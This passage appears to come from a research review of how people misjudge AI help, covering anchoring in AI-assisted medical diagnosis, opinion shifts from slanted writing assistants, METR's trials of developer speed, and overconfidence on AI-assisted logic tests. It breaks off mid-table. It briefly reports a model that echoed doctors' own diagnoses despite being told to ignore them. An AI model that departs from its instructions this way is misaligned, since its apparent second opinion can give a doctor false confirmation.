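In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues varied whether the doctor or a language model answered first. Seventy doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which proposed diagnoses and next steps. Some saw its analysis before giving their own. The others answered first, pasted their answers into the chat and could then revise them. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

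Doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The difference between the two groups' final scores was well within chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the output first scored about 9 points higher, which was statistically significant. They took 631 seconds per case and the others took 688, but this difference was significant only when the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions.

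In this trial, reading the AI's answer first did no detectable harm on average. The AI alone scored about 87%, so moving towards its answer would usually have improved a doctor's own. Among doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 12. The trial did not compare how often each group followed the AI's mistakes, so it can't show whether the order affected overreliance.

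Whether the doctor or the AI answered first also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor answered first, but in only 3% when the AI answered first. Everett and colleagues had told the model to ignore the doctor's answers, but it was apparently influenced by them anyway. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may take the AI's repetition of her own diagnoses as confirmation. The 3% figure is evidence against strong anchoring among the doctors who read the AI's list first, since their own lists nearly always included a diagnosis that wasn't on it.

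Huang and colleagues found the opposite of the veterinary result. Five junior specialists diagnosed the hormone cases alone and then again after reading PULSE's answers. Three other specialists and three trainee doctors had PULSE's answers from the start. The correlation between PULSE's main diagnosis and the doctor's was 0.72 to 0.88 for the specialists who answered first, 0.29 to 0.60 for the other specialists, and 0.39 to 0.75 for the trainees. Accuracy was similar in the two specialist groups, at 48% to 56% for those who answered first and 45% to 60% for the others.

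With so few doctors, and different ones in each group, the gap in agreement could come from differences between individuals. The task may have mattered too, since the doctors who answered first returned to cases they had already diagnosed, with only the AI's opinion as new information. They also had more reason to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists did, because PULSE was right on 57% of the cases and junior specialists working alone on 35%, whereas the veterinary AI was only slightly more accurate than its users. By the calculation of the best weight, people should move further towards the AI's answer when its advantage is larger.

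Experiments with lay people are no more consistent. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which answering first slightly improved accuracy, another in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice, and one of their own earlier experiments, which found no effect. People sometimes change an answer they have already committed to. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, compared with 5% for the radiologists.

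A first opinion from an AI may be easier to reject than one from a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared how radiologists responded to a first reading by an AI and by a person. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader, though (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

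### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Political questions often have no right answer to compare with, unlike those in these medical experiments, so researchers test whether a writer's opinion moves towards the AI's. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For one group, the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue that social media is good, and for the other, that it is bad.

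People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The assistants shifted survey answers by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction.

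Laziness explains part of the effect on the posts. The effect was nearly twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. But the slower writers were still clearly affected, and people wrote an average of 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the AI's words.

Few writers noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, said that its suggestions were not "balanced and reasonable". Yet other people who rated the full sentences it had suggested found that 86% supported the side it had been told to take. The survey question was poor, since someone could find a one-sided suggestion reasonable, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

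It is less clear that people misjudged the assistant's influence on them. About 34% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 20% of those who didn't, said it had inspired or changed their argument. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the effect. But an average shift doesn't show how many people shifted, so some of those who denied any influence may have been right.

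People can reasonably change their minds after reading an argument, but it is a mistake to treat a one-sided set of arguments as a fair sample, which is easy to do if the suggestions seem balanced. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues (2024) tested whether the arguments alone could explain the shift in opinion. Their two experiments had 2,582 participants and covered subjects including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026). Opinions again moved towards the AI's position. Suggestions that appeared as people wrote moved opinions more than ready-written arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

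That extra movement is hard to justify as a response to evidence, but it may not be anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so someone who has just written a paragraph in favour of social media concludes that she likes it. They also point out that the assistant influenced posts from the first sentence and no more strongly later on, whereas its influence should have grown gradually if its arguments were persuading people.

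Most participants in the later experiments did not notice the bias or its influence either. The researchers told some people before they wrote that the AI would be biased and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American. A general warning doesn't identify which of people's thoughts came from the assistant, or what they would have written without it, so they may not know what to correct.

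Writing assistants can influence people's topics and writing style as well as their opinions. The US National Science Foundation's research repository lists two further experiments. In one, 200 people introduced themselves to strangers using an assistant that favoured certain topics, such as work, and the results suggest that it changed what they chose to talk about. In the other, 118 people in India and the United States wrote about their own cultures, and the assistant's suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western writing styles. The participants could have rejected every suggestion, but they may not have thought of a writing style as something to accept or reject.

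### The version nobody wrote

Anchoring could also distort people's view of how much the AI helped. The manager with the travel memo can compare the finished memo with the AI's draft, but not with the memo she would have written alone. If she can no longer think of any approach other than the draft's, she may conclude that she would have had no ideas without it. She also can't take into account any good ideas that the draft kept her from having, because she doesn't know about them.

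She could also underrate the AI's help. When she imagines the memo she would have written, she may unknowingly borrow from the draft she has just read. Her imagined memo would then look much like the AI's, and she might decide that the draft had added nothing new. We can't predict from anchoring alone whether people will overrate or underrate the help.

No experiment seems to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from Fogliato and colleagues. Their radiologists called the AI useful on 36% of images when they saw its output immediately, and on 17% when they made their own diagnosis first. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The two groups took about the same time and were about equally accurate. If they would have done equally well without the AI, they got about the same benefit from it, and at least one group misjudged that benefit.

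The group that gave the AI higher ratings may not be the one that misjudged it. Radiologists rated whether the AI had made them faster on a seven-point scale. Those who saw it at once gave an average of 4.2, close to the neutral midpoint of 4, while those who diagnosed first gave 2.5. The second group may have resented having to reopen a diagnosis it had already finished. Everett and colleagues found no such split when doctors rated their confidence. In their study, 96% of the doctors who saw the AI first and 97% of those who answered first said that its recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

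A direct test would have one group read an AI draft before starting the task and another write their own version before reading the draft. Both groups would then guess how good their work would have been without AI. A third group would do the task without AI, and graders would score its work. If the people who read the draft first guessed lower than the third group's grades, and the people who wrote their own version first guessed about right, that would be good evidence that reading a draft first makes people overrate AI help.

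## Why does AI-assisted work seem faster than it is?

Someone who can't picture the memo they would have written alone also can't say how long it would have taken. Any belief about the time AI saved therefore depends on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without it, and researchers have found cases where these estimates were badly wrong.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The best-known case is METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed bugs and features they already wanted to work on in large open-source projects, whose code is public. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use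 any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

People who had not done the work were further off. The researchers described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate forecast. The economists predicted that AI would cut completion time by 39%, and the specialists said 38%.

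Those forecasts were reasonable given what people knew then. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which developers finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster, and notes that AI can exceed expectations on tasks like that. METR's developers were working on old projects that averaged over a million lines of code, and they had far more knowledge of that code than was available to the AI. They seemed to lose more time on the kinds of task they knew best.

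The AI models in the trial are now long out of date, so the 19% result from early 2025 is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed today. The gap between what the developers believed and the times they recorded is of more lasting interest.

### The developers' own records

The 19% slowdown is based on the developers' own reports of how long they actively worked on each task, both before and after a colleague reviewed the code. These reports would be misleading if developers lost track of time while using AI, so Becker and colleagues checked them against screen recordings, which they had for some of the tasks. On those tasks, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' reports.

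The developers were wrong about AI's average effect, but they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. They could also tell to some extent where AI would be useful. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank.

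The developers' clearest error was therefore in estimating how long the work would have taken without AI. A developer who has just spent 71 minutes on a task with AI knows how long it took. To believe that AI saved 20% of the time, she must think the task would have taken 89 minutes without it. Judging by the trial, it would probably have taken about 60.

The 20% figure comes from a single question about the whole study. Developers answered 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if it had made them twice as slow, and 1 if it had made no difference. They were asked in exit interviews between a day and about six weeks after their last task, so they may have relied on a general impression.

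The developers would have struggled to detect the slowdown in their own records. They forecast that tasks would take just under two hours on average without AI, with a standard deviation of about 73 minutes. A typical developer did eight or nine tasks with AI and seven without. If actual times varied as much as the forecasts, chance would typically make the two averages differ by nearly 40 minutes, while a 19% slowdown would add only about 21 minutes.

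A sensible person gives such noisy evidence little weight. Suppose a developer forecasts a time saving of 24% and thinks she could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points. If her own records then show a 19% slowdown, the rule for combining two uncertain estimates would lower her estimate of the saving to about 21%. If she thinks she could easily be wrong by 20 points, her estimate should fall to about 13%. The developers' average estimate of 20% is close to what people would conclude if they reasoned well but started out too sure of their forecasts.

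The developers could have done better by comparing the time each task took with their own forecast for it, which removes much of the variation in task length. Becker and colleagues did this in their analysis, and they also had the records of all 16 developers.

### Where the time went

The researchers had people watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label what the developers were doing, to within about ten seconds. After they removed recordings with faults or large timing discrepancies, 84 hours remained, covering 74 tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more often.

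Developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and about 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. If a task takes 100 minutes alone and 119 with AI, that is about 5 minutes of waiting and 11 of reviewing and cleaning up, plus time spent prompting. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so much of the reviewing was spent on suggestions they rejected. One said he "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before giving up and doing it himself.

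These shares are rough. The labellers started with the shorter recordings, and developers often did not record small changes they made after a review.

The developers lost time on average even though they were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism as a likely cause, since people who think a tool is saving them time have no reason to stop using it. Several developers also said that being in the study had led them to use AI more than was useful, but those who reported heavier use than normal were slowed down about as much as the others.

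Some developers may have knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. That can be sensible for someone who finds the work more pleasant, but it doesn't show that AI saved them 20% of their time, as they believed.

AI may also have changed what the developers produced. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, though this could be chance (p = 0.16) and longer code isn't necessarily better. A developer who does a more thorough job with AI might compare her time with how long the same thorough job would have taken without it. She would correctly report that AI saved her time on the larger task, while the trial measured a slowdown on the task she had originally listed. This probably doesn't explain the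 whole slowdown, because the developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed less than the others.

### Measurements since early 2025

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. Its February 2026 update covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table compares the results with the first trial. A negative figure means tasks took less time with AI.

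| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16 people) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning from the first trial (10 people) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, newly recruited (47 people) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The margin of error for both newer results includes zero, but both probably understate the time saved. The experiment missed the tasks that participants held back, and also people who refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

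Leaving out even a few tasks can greatly change the measured saving. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 4% on those nine. If she submits only the nine, the experiment shows a saving of 4%. If she submits all ten, her total falls from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of 49%. However, the 20 hours is an estimate of how long the task would take without AI, and developers got that kind of estimate wrong in the first trial.

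Newer tools have also made it harder to record how long a task takes. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an AI agent ran, and did not know how to divide the time between the two tasks. In the first trial, people could at least report accurately how long they had spent with AI. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

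The threefold gain in self-reported speed comes from METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026. Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 a year later. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, so people with strong views about AI may be overrepresented. Seven respondents said AI had multiplied their value by at least ten on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating the gain.

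Self-reported gains in speed can be large even when nobody misjudges anything. Suppose a researcher uses AI to do an analysis in 10 hours that would have taken her 15 without it, and spends another 10 hours on charts that would have taken 60. She can truthfully say that her 20 hours of work would have taken 75 without AI, so she was nearly four times as fast. But she would not have made most of the charts without AI. On the analysis, which she would have done anyway, she was only 1.5 times as fast.

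METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a more recent pilot study from November, compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI. Researchers gave participants eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster, randomly assigning them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The gain over working without AI could be larger, since even the older model was newer than those in the first trial.

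METR also estimated that Anthropic as a whole was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The pace at which models improve also depends on much more than how long each employee's tasks take.

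The later evidence makes it likely that AI now saves many programmers time, perhaps a lot, but it doesn't show whether they still overestimate the saving. When METR published its survey, its own early-2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had collected both self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

### Small tasks with a chatbot

Researchers can measure both sides of the comparison more easily when tasks take a minute or two. Yu and colleagues, whose May 2026 paper defined the speedup illusion, ran three studies with a total of 2,691 people, using GPT-4o as the chatbot. The 24 tasks included adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you message, and each type had an easy and a harder version.

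In the second study, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take, and 1,001 people did the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,001 to work alone or use the chatbot, and chatbot users had to send at least one prompt.

| Average seconds per task | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, all tasks | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Actual, all tasks | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |
| Actual, easy versions only | 60.2 | 70.2 | −10.0 |

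People accurately predicted how long the work would take them alone, but with AI it took twice as long as they expected. AI saved 7.5 seconds on average, which was not statistically significant. Since the easy versions took ten seconds longer with AI, the harder ones must have taken about 25 seconds less, if both kinds were equally common. People were right that AI saves time on some tasks, but they expected it to save much more, and to save time on tasks where it didn't.

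The ten-second loss partly reflects the rules of the experiment, since nobody would normally have to use a chatbot to add 27 and 56. In the first study, 498 people could choose whether to use AI. They used it on 47% of tasks, while people asked in advance said they would use it on 33%. AI again made no significant difference to the time taken.

The third study tested whether experience corrects the error. Participants first did two tasks with AI, did two tasks alone, or filled in a personality questionnaire. They then did two easy tasks in which they could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Those who had started alone did not use AI less than the questionnaire group, so the difference seems to come from having used AI.

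That could be habit. But people who had used AI also agreed less strongly that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues conclude that using AI makes the illusion worse. Working alone may instead have taught people how quickly they could do such tasks, which the AI users had no chance to learn. Participants in general also agreed that the easy tasks were quicker alone, so the illusion was weaker when they were asked directly than when they predicted times in seconds.

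These results apply to a narrow setting. The participants were paid online workers with little at stake, every task took less than five minutes, and the model, GPT-4o, is old. The researchers recruited the forecasters separately from the people who did the tasks, but 307 of the 600 forecasters also did the tasks, which could have affected their forecasts or their times. Some people in the AI groups may have spent extra time prompting the chatbot out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had, rather than to save time.

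Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in a companion paper with 1,237 participants. People predicted that AI would save 68.5 seconds, but tasks took almost a minute longer with AI than they expected. The companion paper isn't an independent replication, because it has the same authors and uses nearly the same tasks.

### Does easier work feel shorter?

People may judge time partly by effort, so that a task that felt easy seems to have been quick, though psychologists who study judgements of duration have a more complicated view. In a 1997 review of the experiments, Richard Block and Dan Zakay distinguish prospective judgements, where people know in advance that they will have to say how long something took, from retrospective ones, where they find out only afterwards.

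People making a prospective judgement pay some attention to time itself. A demanding task leaves less attention for this, so they notice less time passing and the task seems shorter. People making a retrospective judgement have to reconstruct the duration from memory, and a period seems longer if they remember more happening in it. In a later review with Peter Hancock, Block and Zakay found that harder mental work shortened prospective judgements but lengthened retrospective ones.

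If AI makes work easier, the two kinds of judgement should therefore err in opposite directions. Someone who never thought about the time should remember the work as shorter than it was, while someone watching the time should feel it pass slowly. AI-assisted work can also be eventful, with several prompts, failed attempts and corrections, which would make it seem longer in memory. According to the theory, then, lower effort can make work seem faster than it is, but only under some conditions.

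Neither of the main experiments directly tested whether low effort makes time feel shorter. METR's developers kept a record of their time, and Yu and colleagues asked people to predict how long tasks would take, not to estimate the time afterwards. A direct test would time people with a hidden clock and ask them right afterwards how long they took. If low effort does make time feel shorter, people who used AI should underestimate their times more than those who worked alone.

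The indirect evidence that people infer speed from ease is mixed. In the companion paper, AI made the tasks feel easier but did not significantly change the average time they took, and Yu and colleagues suggest that this greater ease may have contributed to the illusion. They also report that people who dislike thinking predicted larger savings, although this rests on two questionnaire items that only just reached significance. But in the third study of the larger paper, using AI changed people's beliefs about how much time it saves, with no detectable effect on their beliefs about how much effort it saves. If people were inferring speed from ease, both beliefs should probably have changed.

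Surveys of programmers also suggest that people can tell ease and speed apart. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked technical workers who use coding agents about their mental load and the hours AI had saved them. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.11. About 31% said agents had increased their mental load, and one respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot and found that 86% were satisfied with it, although around 60% said it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied but reported saving only 30 minutes a week.

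These correlations compare different people, who may use the rating scales differently, so they can't rule out that a given person mistakes easy work for fast work. But they count against the idea that liking a tool is enough to make people report large time savings. People can also prefer a tool for reasons other than speed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study in which most participants preferred working with Copilot, although it improved neither their speed nor their success rate.

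### Losing track of time

AI might also make people pay less attention to how much time is passing. A developer who reads social media while the model writes code may not count those minutes as work on the task. One developer in METR's study said he spent time on Twitter while he waited.

The trial's screen recordings provide a partial test. If developers had left waiting time out of their reported hours, the recordings would have shown a clearly larger slowdown than the reports did, but the two differed by only one percentage point. So uncounted waiting time did not noticeably distort the reported hours, at least among people who knew they had to keep a record. Most people who use AI at work keep no such record and might lose track of time much more easily.

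People may also feel less rushed when they use AI. In a programming experiment with a 25-minute limit, *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that the 62 people with AI reported less time pressure, effort and frustration than the 14 without it. But they also completed more of the work, so they had good reason to feel less rushed. Their ratings don't show that they misjudged how much time had passed.

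### Forgetting the prompts and the checking

When people imagine getting help from AI, they may think of how fast the model answers and forget how long prompting takes. In Yu and colleagues' second study, people spent an average of 48.7 seconds on prompting and 37.6 seconds reading and using the response. Forecasters had predicted 43.3 seconds for the whole task, less than the prompting alone took. In the companion paper, the model took about three seconds to respond.

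The forecasters expected help from a person to save less time than help from a chatbot. When Yu and colleagues asked some of them to imagine help from another, highly intelligent participant, they predicted that it would reduce the time only from 94 to 83 seconds. They may have allowed for the time a person needs to listen and think, but forgotten the time they would need to explain the task to a chatbot.

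Reading an AI's response can take longer than writing the prompt. One task in the companion paper asked people to build a logical argument with the same structure as an example. GPT-4o tended to give long answers that were hard to follow, and people spent almost two minutes longer on the response than on the prompt. They had predicted that AI would save them more than two minutes, but they took 111 seconds longer with it than without it.

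All this fits the idea that people leave the steps around the model's answer out of their time estimates, but doesn't test it. The researchers could test it by asking people to predict the time for prompting, waiting and reading separately. If the total were close to the actual time, that would suggest that people know about these steps but overlook them when they make a single overall guess.

People who use AI every day at work do notice some of the extra work it creates. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers twice, 69% thought they spent less time across six kinds of task, and 82% said so about writing code in the second survey. On average, they reported spending less time on every task except reviewing code. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 21% of respondents described the extra work of prompting and steering the AI, and 18%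 described the extra work of checking its output.

They are less likely to count costs to other people. That survey asked only about hours saved by the respondent's own tool, so it left out time spent on AI-generated material from colleagues. Engineering leaders in a survey by the software company Atlassian said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). A developer can therefore be right that AI saved her an hour even if her team as a whole saved nothing.

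### Remembering the best moments

People may base their overall impression on a few dramatic successes. One of METR's developers had never worked with Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project, and thought AI had saved him three hours. Suppose a developer has one success like that and loses 25 minutes on each of nine other tasks. AI has slowed her down by 45 minutes in total, but she may well remember the three hours and forget the losses because each was too small to stand out.

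It is plausible that memorable successes inflate people's estimates of how much time AI saves them, but METR's trial can't confirm this because the developers gave only one estimate for the whole study. If memorable successes do have this effect, people who estimate the saving after each task should give a lower average than people who give one estimate at the end.

Yu and colleagues suggest that people may predict shorter times for AI-assisted work because they lack vivid memories of it. AI is new, so people may not have a detailed picture of what using it involves. If that were the main cause, frequent users should make smaller errors, but in the companion paper, how often people used AI did not predict the size of the error.

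### Expecting AI to be fast

The simplest explanation, which fits both main experiments, is that people already believe AI saves time and learn little from using it that could change their minds. METR's experts overestimated the saving more than the developers did. The experts had not worked on the tasks, so ease, lost time and vivid moments during the work can't explain their forecasts. The developers' estimate of the saving fell only from 24% to 20% after many hours of work. In the third study by Yu and colleagues, using AI did not correct people's belief that it saves time.

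Expectations could also explain why self-reports differ so much between groups. In METR's 2026 survey, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the early-2025 trial, and METR leans towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. But it also thinks they may have given too much weight to an old result, or that AI may help less with their work.

According to InfoQ, the share of developers in Atlassian's survey who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. AI tools improved a lot over that period, so it seems unlikely that actual time savings fell that much. Developers may have become more realistic, or they may have got used to working with AI and forgotten how long things used to take. The survey may also have reached different kinds of developers each year.

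None of these studies randomly changed what people expected before they used AI, so the evidence that prior expectations matter comes from ruling out other explanations and from patterns that other causes could also produce. Researchers could test this directly by telling one group that AI usually speeds up a certain kind of task, telling another that AI usually slows it down, and giving both the same tool and tasks. If the groups took equally long but reported different savings, their expectations must have shaped the estimates.

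## Do people mistake the AI's performance for their own?

Programmers who overestimate how much time AI saves them are mainly misjudging the tool, but people can also misjudge their own ability. A student who writes an essay with a chatbot may think the essay is better than it is, or she may think she could now write one just as good without help. She mistakes the AI's performance for her own only in the second case, but most experiments measure the first kind of belief.

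Both errors could have the same cause. People who work something out alone get stuck, hesitate between two answers or need several attempts, so they know they may be wrong. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent AI answers weaken these signals of difficulty, so people accept answers they would otherwise have checked. They may also take the lack of struggle as a sign that they understand the subject.

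### Searching online and feeling knowledgeable

Psychologists tested a similar idea with search engines before chatbots were common. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments on whether looking up explanations online changes how much people think they know. People who had searched rated their own knowledge more highly than people who had not. This held even for subjects unrelated to their searches, according to Pacific Standard's *Searching the Internet Creates an Illusion of Knowledge*. The searches could not have taught them about those subjects, so the higher ratings did not reflect new knowledge.

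The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. The effect remained when both groups spent the same time and saw the same content, and even when the search turned up nothing useful. Those who had searched also expected their brains to be more active while they answered unrelated questions. That prediction has nothing to do with access to a search engine, so the effect can't be explained by people thinking they were being asked what they could explain with the internet's help.

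Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found the effect again in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain more highly than people who read the same explanations without searching. Searching therefore raised people's confidence without giving them more information. Because these were ratings, not test results, they don't show how accurately either group judged its ability.

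In NPR's *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* (2015), Fisher suggests that people claim online knowledge as their own because looking something up is effortless and they don't have to admit ignorance by asking for help. A chatbot takes even less effort, since the user doesn't have to choose between web pages. But using one is more like asking another person, which might remind users that the knowledge isn't theirs. The search experiments therefore don't show whether people make the same mistake with AI.

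### A law-school test with ChatGPT

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports the LSAT experiment in which people using AI overestimated their scores. The researchers recruited 274 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave them 20 logic problems to solve with GPT-4o. Participants had to send at least one prompt per problem, and afterwards they guessed how many problems they had got right. The researchers excluded 28 people, mostly for failing an attention check or finishing too quickly, and analysed the other 246. They compared the results with an earlier study of 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI and averaged 9.45.

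A second study added its own group without AI and promised a bonus for accurate guesses.

| | Average score out of 20 | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI (246 people) | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Second study, with AI (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Second study, without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In the second study, people with AI scored 3.6 points higher than people without it, and their guesses of their own scores were 3.5 points higher. Both groups overestimated their scores by about the same amount. This comparison doesn't support the claim that *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the title of a news release from HIIT, a Finnish research institute.

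In the first study's statistical model, AI users seemed about twice as biased as the earlier sample, but that sample had taken the test in a different study. The difference disappeared once Fernandes and colleagues collected their own comparison group. However, they don't report assigning people to the two groups at random, and 43 of the 48 people they excluded came from the group without AI. They excluded most of the 48 for finishing too quickly, which may have changed that group's average score, its average guess or both.

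Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". If we read the ratings as percentages, average confidence in the second study was about 75% without AI and 85% with it, while accuracy was 49% and 67%. By this measure, AI raised accuracy more than confidence, and overconfidence fell from about 27 points to 18. People were no better or worse with AI at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The AUC for this ability, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without.

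The first study also asked people how many problems they would have solved without AI. Their average answer was 11.64 before the test and 11.61 after it. Working through 20 problems with ChatGPT therefore did not raise their opinion of their own reasoning, which is evidence against them mistaking the AI's performance for their own.

Participants overrated the AI, guessing after the test that GPT-4o alone would have solved about 18 of the 20 problems, when it averaged 13.65. About 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who does that and thinks the AI gets 18 right will expect a high score. Participants may therefore have overestimated their own scores mostly because they believed AI answers were more accurate than they are.

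People who said they knew more about how AI works overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies. The questionnaire asked people to rate their own knowledge, and someone who exaggerates what they know about AI may also exaggerate their test score, so the correlation doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse at judging themselves. The researchers did not give the questionnaire to the group without AI, so they can't tell whether the link depends on using AI.

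### How luck and the limits of a scale can look like overconfidence

Low scorers often overestimate themselves more than high scorers do, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Some of this pattern can arise by chance. Suppose 100 people take a 20-question test, each with an even chance of getting each question right, and all expect to score about 10. Through luck alone, the lowest-scoring quarter will average about 7 and the highest-scoring quarter about 13. The low scorers will seem to have overestimated themselves by 3 points and the high scorers to have underestimated themselves by 3, although everyone judged their own ability correctly.

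This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with an extreme result on one measure to be closer to average on another. It can make low scorers seem to overestimate themselves, but good and bad luck cancel out across a whole group, so it can't explain the average overestimate of nearly 4 points on the LSAT problems.

The maximum score also limits how much people can overestimate their results. Someone who got 19 out of 20 can overestimate their score by only one point, while someone who got 9 can overestimate it by 11. Low scorers can therefore look more overconfident just because they have more room to overestimate. People with AI scored higher, so they had less room, and comparing raw overestimates might understate how much AI had inflated their confidence.

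Fernandes and colleagues tried to correct for both problems with a model that separated skill from luck and treated a guess of 20 as "20 or more". In the second study, they still found no clear difference in average bias between people with and without AI. Among people who worked without AI, they found that the less skilled overestimated themselves more than the more skilled did, but there was no clear sign of this among people who worked with AI.

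AI users' scores varied less than those of people who didn't use AI (a standard deviation of 2.4 compared with 3.6), probably because so many AI users submitted answers from the same model. That left smaller differences in performance for people to misjudge, so the low scorers hadn't necessarily become better at judging themselves. In the first study, even the 22 best performers, who all scored 16, guessed they had scored 17.7 on average.

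### Code that runs but isn't secure

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. The study randomly gave 33 people an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and had 14 others work without one. Both groups could use the web. The table shows how many people in each group wrote a fully secure solution to each task.

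| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
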